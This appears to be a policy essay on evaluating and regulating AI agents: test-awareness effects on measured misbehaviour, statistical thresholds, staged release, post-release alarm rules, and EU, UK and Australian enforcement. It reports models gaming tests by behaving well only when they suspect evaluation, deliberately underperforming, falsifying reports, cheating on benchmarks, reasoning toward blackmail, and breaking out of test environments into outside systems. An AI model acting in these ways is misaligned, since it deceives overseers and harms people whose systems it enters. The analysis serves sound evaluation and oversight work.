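Several experiments have found that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that greater awareness of tests might have distorted the result, and the two organisations found that reasoning about being in a test did reduce covert actions. If awareness alone explained the fall, o3 must have learned to recognise about 97% of the tests it used to fail and to behave well in them. Some real improvement seems more likely, but the two rates don't show how much.

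Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety, according to Bharadwaj's summary on the Alignment Forum.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task containing a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

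Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on a wider set of such traps, about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, a company could truthfully report that its new model cheats a third as often as the old one, even though customers might notice no difference.

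Sceptics have good evidence that a model can remark on a test without changing what it does. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, the model could falsify its answers to a safety board. It reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Another scenario tested whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. There, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% of runs at the end of capability training to 54.5% in the released model, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

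Hsu and Arnesen (2026) make the most careful case in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often misstated what the test measured.

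Such an experiment has a weakness, because an agent that already suspects a test learns nothing from the announcement. The announcement could then have no effect even if awareness had already changed the agent's behaviour. But the result about purposes is hard to explain away, and it fits the findings of Højmark and colleagues. A model's behaviour seems to depend less on whether it thinks it is in a test than on what it thinks the test rewards.

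That would also explain the odd pattern in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026), which compares three kinds of misconduct. Telling models about the evaluation shifted all of them towards what looked like the safer side. They distorted information less and carried out fewer risky actions, but in the test for deliberate underperformance they did slightly worse at the task. Under a threshold rule that requires a minimum level of usefulness, a model that knows it is being tested could therefore appear more honest and less useful than it is.

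### Mistaking real systems for a test

Recognising a test can also raise a model's measured misbehaviour rate. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an invented scenario as a puzzle, a test of its abilities or a hacking contest. In one case, Gemini described blackmail in its reasoning as the solution to the puzzle.

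Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.05% of real tasks but in 0.3% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and treats the rest as real tasks, its measured rate is 0.25%. It therefore fails a 0.1% limit, although its rate in real use is half that limit. This would be a false fail, and a company might reasonably ask the regulator to ignore every run in which the model recognised the test.

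The regulator should count misbehaviour even when the model believed it was in a test, because models can mistake real systems for tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

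The models had been told something false, which partly excuses them. But a user can also tell an agent that a live database is only a copy, or the agent can wrongly conclude this by itself. If an agent mistakes 1 real task in 1,000 for an exercise and does something destructive in a tenth of those, it does so in 1 task in 10,000. That rate would hardly matter for mistakes in a document, but a limit on irreversible damage might be stricter, and this error alone would then exceed it.

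Testers could measure the error separately by giving an agent mixed evidence about whether a system is real and counting how often it acts as if nothing could go wrong. They would have to run these tests on systems where the agent can't cause real harm.

### Realistic scenarios

The most direct correction is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, OpenAI found that models mentioned tests far less often in evaluations based on real conversations than in its usual pre-release tests. Deployment simulation has the same advantage.

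Realistic tests are much harder to build for the failures that worry regulators most. Evaluators can easily replay a genuine request to summarise a contract, but they have no past examples of a genuine chance to seize control of a company's servers, and an invented scenario can look contrived however much work goes into it. Connecting the agent to real systems would remove many of the clues that it is being tested, but Anthropic's incidents show the risk of doing so.

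A realistic test also doesn't help with a model that tries to please graders both in tests and in real use. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed model as a grader. Such a model might behave well whenever it believed someone was checking, so its behaviour would look the same in tests and in monitored use.

### Reporting awareness beside the rate

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Needham and colleagues proposed that testers report a model's awareness of being tested as a separate measurement. Such reporting has already helped readers avoid relying on weak results. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and cited the model's high awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the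 company, a test like that should not count as a pass.

Readers need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the change, in size or even in direction. The objection is fair, because with a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.1% and awareness in 43% of runs, the rate in the runs without suspicion could be anywhere from zero to 0.18%.

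Reporting the failure rate separately for runs in which the model showed no suspicion is worth requiring, but that rate can mislead because models probably recognise some scenarios more easily than others. Suppose a test has 5,000 routine tasks, on which an unsuspecting agent makes false reports 0.2% of the time, and 5,000 strong temptations, on which it does so 0.8% of the time, for an average of 0.5%. If the agent recognises 61% of the routine tasks and 99% of the temptations, only 50 of the 2,000 unrecognised runs are temptations, and the failure rate across those 2,000 is about 0.22%. Reweighting the two groups would correct this in principle, but 50 runs are far too few to measure a rate of 0.8%.

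An experiment gives better evidence. The tester runs the same scenarios with and without a cue, as peralice did, or with different statements of what the test is for, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and reports how much the failure rate changes. A large change is a good reason to distrust the headline figure, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have suspected a test in every version.

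A regulator should not set a limit on how often a model mentions tests, because a company could meet it by training the model to stop mentioning them. The model might still recognise them. In a scenario about falsifying logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of o3's capability training and its release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to state its reasons. They warn that training directly against such reasoning, or against a probe, may only make the reasoning harder to detect.

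### A larger safety margin

If the model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the cautious approach is to divide the measured rate by 1 − a, where a is the share of test runs in which it suspects one. At 80% awareness, this multiplies the rate by five, so a model would need a measured rate below 1 in 5,000 to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. The multiplication has to apply to the upper bound on the measured rate, because an aware model is quite likely to score zero, and multiplying zero by five leaves it unchanged.

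The factor is very sensitive to errors in a, the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If testers count awareness in 80% of runs but miss silent recognition in another 10%, they will use a factor of five instead of ten. If the true share is 95%, the factor should be twenty, and no margin would be enough for a model that recognised every test. A margin is therefore reasonable when awareness is moderate, but above some level, perhaps half of all runs, the regulator would do better to demand a different test.

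A margin is also appropriate only if models misbehave less when they know they are being tested. The agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied misbehaved more in tests than in use, so a margin would add to an existing overestimate. A company that can show the same pattern with a comparison like theirs has a good argument for a smaller margin.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns in its internal activity that are associated with tests. According to Longterm Wiki, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the misalignment rate rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

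This result is the best reason for a threshold rule to account for test recognition. A rate of zero would have met any limit, even if it had been multiplied to allow for error. The higher figures suggest that the zero score depended partly on Sonnet 4.5 recognising the tests, but they come from alignment tests, so they don't estimate how often it misbehaved for users.

Changing a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested can damage the model in other ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour may be a side effect. When Heidari and colleagues changed this activity too much, one model began to return empty answers. A tester should therefore make random changes of the same size as a comparison, and check that the model can still do ordinary work. The method may also suppress awareness only partly, in which case the true effect of awareness could be larger than the measured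 one.

The method of Højmark and colleagues provides a different check. A company could train two copies of its model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, run the same test on both, and report the two rates. A rate that stayed at 0.05% in both copies would be much stronger evidence of safety than one that moved from 0.05% to 5%. This procedure can also disturb the measurement. Both sets of training documents made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than it had before the training, probably because all the documents discussed honesty.

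Both checks require access to the model's weights, so a regulator would probably have to choose the scenarios, keep them secret until the model is frozen, and then let the company run the checks. OpenAI already combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that deliberately look for misalignment, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). Only monitoring covers the model's real work, and it produces results after the model is already in use.

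## From test result to enforcement

A test result keeps a model off the market only if someone has the authority to act on it. Suppose an agent makes 15 false reports in the test of 19,440 tasks, where the limit is 12. The rule has to specify whether the company may release the agent to a few customers, run more tests, or argue that the result is misleading. It also has to cover what happens if an agent passes and later gets worse.

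### Who runs the test

The company knows its own system best but gains most from a pass, so it should leave the certification test to an outside firm or a government body. That tester needs more than an ordinary customer account:

- the frozen model, with the instructions, tools and filters that users will get
- enough computing capacity for the planned number of runs
- complete logs, including the chain of thought
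- a way to run secret scenarios without the company reading them
- for checks on test recognition, the model's weights, or company staff who will run the experiments under supervision

The tester also needs time. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States offers developers a voluntary 30-day review before release. At ten minutes per task, five copies of an agent could finish 19,440 tasks in 30 days. Testing against a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 450 copies in the same period.

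Companies can withhold voluntary access. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a regulator cannot enforce a threshold if the company decides each time whether to allow the test.

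### What each result triggers

The test of 19,440 tasks can end in three ways, at 95% confidence.

| False reports | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | The company may release the tested system |
| 13 to 27 | The rate could be on either side | No release yet, but the company may add runs under a rule fixed in advance |
| 28 or more | The rate is above 1 in 1,000 | No release until the company has found the cause, changed the model and passed a new test |

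To tell the last two apart, testers have to finish the run instead of stopping at the thirteenth failure. The extra testing is worthwhile because an inconclusive result often comes from a good agent. An agent whose true rate is half the threshold makes 13 to 27 false reports about 18% of the time and almost never makes 28 or more. Any added runs should count as part of the same attempt, so that a company cannot use them to get around a limit on attempts.

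deVadoss proposes that a pass cover only one fixed system and mix of tasks. Under that rule, the agent in the earlier example could serve only offices, because it met the limit for them but missed it for software firms.

### Three kinds of gate

Under a hard gate, the company may not release the model to anyone until it passes. This suits failures that nobody can undo and open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they publish the weights. However, a hard gate delays release whenever a good agent fails by chance. It also depends entirely on scenarios that testers chose before anyone used the agent for real work.

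Staged release lets the company serve more customers as the evidence grows. The company can accept a higher upper bound in the early stages because fewer people are exposed to the agent.

| Stage | Tasks checked | False reports allowed | Upper bound after a pass | Tasks a day then permitted | False reports a day at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 473 test tasks | 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
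| 2 | 1,549 real tasks | 3 | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 19,440 real tasks | 12 | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |

An agent at half the threshold has a 97% chance of passing the first two stages, so a company with a good product reaches customers quickly. An agent at twice the threshold has a 47% chance of passing them. If it did, it would make about 200 false reports a day until the third check stopped it, as it almost certainly would. That risk seems acceptable for false completion because it allows testing on real work, but it would be unacceptable for an agent that might wipe a hospital's records. The first customers are volunteers, who may set easier tasks than later customers, so the tester should compare the mix of tasks at each stage.

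Under the third design, a model that fails the test is presumed unsafe, but the developer may rebut that presumption with other evidence. For example, the developer might show that its software checks every report and corrects most false ones before users see them.

The value of this design depends on whether rebuttals succeed more often for good agents than for bad ones. If 10% of rebuttals succeed for agents exactly at the threshold, such an agent's chance of approval rises from 5% to 14.5%. If 60% succeed for agents at half the threshold, their chance of rejection falls from 18% to about 7%. A regulator should therefore list in advance the kinds of evidence it will accept. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 on the argument that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. A regulator could accept such an argument if the company had usage records to support it.

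### Bright lines and judgement

A fixed number lets a company plan and lets outsiders see whether the regulator has applied the rule. It is also hard to lobby against in an individual case, and applying it takes fewer staff than judging each case. Case-by-case judgement also tends to favour whichever side has more information, usually the company.

Any threshold is arbitrary near the cutoff, since an agent with 12 failures is hardly safer than one with 13. Companies will tune their models to whatever the regulator counts, and a model can pass despite serious failures that nobody thought to count. A threshold can also remain after the reasons for it no longer apply, as eventually happened with the FDA's margins for diabetes drugs.

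Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are over-optimistic because the technology changes so fast. She proposes that the regulator publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, and require each developer to disclose its decisions. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes in a capability test, so that a refusal could not make the model look less capable. In a misbehaviour test, counting refusals as clean runs makes a model look safer. Better statistics cannot settle such questions. Disclosure would let outsiders argue about them, but would not by itself stop a release.

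The choice between a fixed limit and a judgement depends mostly on how well testers can count the harm. A fixed limit works for false completion, which they can count almost directly. Every test for loss of control is a surrogate, so someone has to weigh a pass against other evidence. For such risks, a regulator could set a one-way limit, where exceeding it would always block release but meeting it would not be sufficient for approval.

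### When a changed model needs a new test

Companies change their products too often for a full test after every edit to be practical. Some changes clearly justify one: new weights, a tool that gives the agent a new ability, a new kind of customer, or software that sends some requests to a different model.

For smaller changes, such as reworded instructions, a short screening test would be enough. The company could run 2,000 tasks and go ahead if the agent makes no more than three false reports. An agent that still makes one false report per 2,000 tasks would pass 98% of the time, while one that has deteriorated to 1 in 200 would pass only 1% of the time. The test is much less likely to catch a modest decline, since an agent at 1 in 500 would still pass 43% of the time. The company should therefore repeat the full test periodically, even if every change was small.

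The regulator has to define the categories of change, because a company that defines them itself will classify most of its changes as minor. Volkswagen changed its cars' software during routine maintenance and told customers that the update was an improvement.

### What a test before release cannot show

An upper bound from a test applies to the tested system doing tasks like the tested ones. If a share s of real tasks has some feature that no test task had, and u is the upper bound for the rest, then the test guarantees only that

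overall rate ≤ (1 − s) × u + s

If u is 0.1% and s is only 1%, the guarantee weakens to about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. The true rate on the untested tasks is probably far below the 100% the formula allows, but the test provides no evidence of that.

Such features arise automatically as time passes. An agent may keep notes about each customer and behave differently after six months of them, or start dealing with other companies' agents that did not exist when it was tested. Users may give it harder work as they come to trust it. If an agent will start misbehaving only after an event that cannot occur in the test, it is exactly as likely to get a clean result as an agent that never will misbehave, so no number of test runs can distinguish the two. Only observation after release can distinguish them, which is also why regulators check vehicles in use.

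### Measuring the rate in real use

Complaints are a poor measure of misbehaviour rates because users report only the failures they notice. Checking a random sample of finished tasks works better, but it means examining people's private work.

As one compromise, the company could run an automatic grader inside its own systems and pass only totals to the regulator. The grader from the earlier example catches 90% of false completions and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest reports. In a sample of 20,000 tasks from an agent at the threshold, it would flag about 118, of which 18 would be actual false completions. Reviewers would read only those 118, with names removed. The regulator could plant known false reports among the agent's reports to check that the grader still catches them.

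Totals can also reveal something about a customer if the group is small. Differential privacy, a standard protection, adds random noise to each published count so that one person's data barely affects the result. If each person contributes at most one task, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At an ε of 0.5, that is about 2.8. A count of 18 already varies by about 4 through chance, so the noise reduces accuracy only slightly here, but it would obscure a count of two.

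Users who refuse monitoring are harder to account for. If 60% of tasks come from users who agree to monitoring, and the misbehaviour rate on those tasks is 0.05%, the overall rate exceeds 0.1% whenever the rate on the remaining tasks is above 0.175%. Business customers often have the strictest confidentiality terms and the most to lose from a false report. A company could ask some of them to run the grader on their own systems and return only the count.

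Real tasks also come without a prepared answer. A program can rerun the tests in a software project, but it usually cannot tell whether an agent read all the documents it claims to have read. For such tasks, the tool logs are often the best evidence.

### An alarm rule

Someone watching a rate every day will eventually see a bad week by chance. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection, sets a consistent standard for when to react.

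Suppose the regulator is content with a rate of 1 in 2,000 and wants to hear quickly if it reaches 1 in 500. The score starts at zero. Every confirmed false report adds 1 point and every clean task subtracts 1/923 of a point, but the score never goes below zero. An alarm sounds at 5 points. The 923 comes from the two rates:

ln(0.002 / 0.0005) / ln(0.9995 / 0.998) = 923

Here is how the score might move after a faulty update.

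| Checked task | Score before the failure | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 1,200 | 1.14 | 2.14 |
| 1,600 | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 1,900 | 2.38 | 3.38 |
| 2,100 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| 2,200 | 4.06 | 5.06 (alarm) |

If the company checks 2,000 tasks a day, an agent that consistently misbehaves in 1 task in 2,000 sets off a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. If its rate jumps to 1 in 500, the alarm goes off after about two and a half days on average. At exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 18 days.

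The floor at zero prevents a good record from delaying detection of a sudden decline. Without it, an agent that spent a year at 1 in 2,000 would build up a score of about −426. If it then deteriorated to 1 in 500, the alarm would take nearly eight months to go off.

If a company's agent handles 10 million tasks a day and sends a false report in 1 of every 500, it would send about 50,000 false reports in the two and a half days before the alarm. Checking 20,000 tasks a day, with the alarm set at 7 points to keep false alarms rare, would cut the delay to about nine hours.

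### Withdrawing approval

After an alarm, reviewers should confirm the failures before they end an approval, because the grader may have changed or users may have moved to harder tasks. This check takes hours, and in the meantime the company could stop accepting new customers and switch off the agent's riskiest permissions. If the failures are real, the company should return to the last approved version and keep the new one out of use until it passes another full test.

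Returning to the old version works only if the company keeps it running and customers can switch to it without breaking their own systems. The regulator could require the company to rehearse the switch as a condition of approval. It should be quicker to withdraw approval when the old version is nearly as good, and should act at once if the failures are irreversible. Open-weight models can't be rolled back this way, because the developer can withdraw only its own copy.

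### The powers in the EU AI Act

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself and, according to Mills, require source code, model weights and access to the systems that host the model. Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

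The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

These are powers to inspect and recall, and the Act does not require every model to pass a check before release. The burden of proof also differs from that in a threshold rule. The Commission can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so an inconclusive test leaves the model on sale. Providers write their own acceptance criteria under the Code of Practice, so, as Martino Lena argues, the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over.

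The AI Office started by sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, sees the requests as the end of a cooperative period in which companies could prepare.

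The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), though the whole AI Office may have more. A team of that size could audit a few companies' tests thoroughly but could not run tests of 20,000 tasks on every new model, so enforcement will depend heavily on outside evaluators.

### Proposals in Britain and Australia

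The UK's AI Security Institute is a strong testing body, but no law backs it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists and that the government cannot rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. His statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

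In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went considerably further. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others include having no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The Institute is not a regulator, and when its assessment differs from a company's, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

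The committee also lists weak controls on what companies do with models before release. A check at release could not have prevented the incident OpenAI confirmed in July, in which two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

A British AI law looks unlikely for now. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected one because it could cut Britain off from the newest models. Any country that makes up a small part of a company's market faces this risk. The risk is a better argument against unusual national tests than against a power to stop a dangerous model, and countries could reduce it by accepting one another's test results.

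Australia, a smaller market than Britain, is going ahead with binding standards for developers of the most advanced models and a regulator to enforce them. The prime minister announced the plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents to the government rapidly. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

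Australia has no bill yet. The government announced its plan without a date for introducing one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Later that month, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reported that legislation was expected in early 2027 and that the civil penalties were still unspecified. Neither Australia nor the EU has said which test methods would satisfy its requirements, so both could still adopt a decision rule that states the number of runs.

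### Penalties for false reports

Enforcing a threshold rule depends on usage records, logs and monitoring totals that the company supplies, and a company with a bad result has a reason to alter them. The AI Act allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for withholding it.

Whether a fine deters a company depends partly on the chance of getting caught. If releasing a model three months early is worth €400 million to a company, and the company has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed €2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the Act's maximum is €1.5 billion. Doubling the chance of detection would reduce the necessary fine to €1 billion, which the Act allows. Unannounced audits, planted failures and protection for whistleblowers may therefore deter cheating more than a higher maximum fine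 would.

The penalty for concealing a bad result should also be much larger than the cost of reporting one. A company that promptly reports an alarm should normally face only a retest and some lost sales. Heavy fines for the failures themselves would give the company's staff a reason to look for them less carefully.

### Who pays the tester

A testing firm that the developer chooses and pays may lose the next contract if it fails the developer's model. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits but are still learning about such problems, as Johnson reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

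AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every leading developer to let several independent organisations work inside it. The developer should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.

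*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large loopholes in the Forum's more detailed standard. The standard covers evaluators' current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. And no disclosure rule can deal with an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will lose them access to the next model.

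That fear would largely disappear if the law guaranteed access and the regulator chose the tester. Developers could pay a fee into a public fund, based on the number of test runs. The regulator would then assign a tester at random from an approved list and pay it the same amount whatever the result. Banning testers from taking a job with the developer for a year or two afterwards would close another loophole, though it would also discourage some skilled people from becoming testers.

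In July, the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from a provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations attended and asked for clearer criteria on finance and management, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The Office describes the proposal as its current view, which may change.

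Government testers need protection too. Mills cites an Associated Press report that staff at the US federal testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A regulator that promotes a country's AI industry and also tests its models has its own conflict of interest. One safeguard is for a second body to repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests, without telling the first tester which ones.
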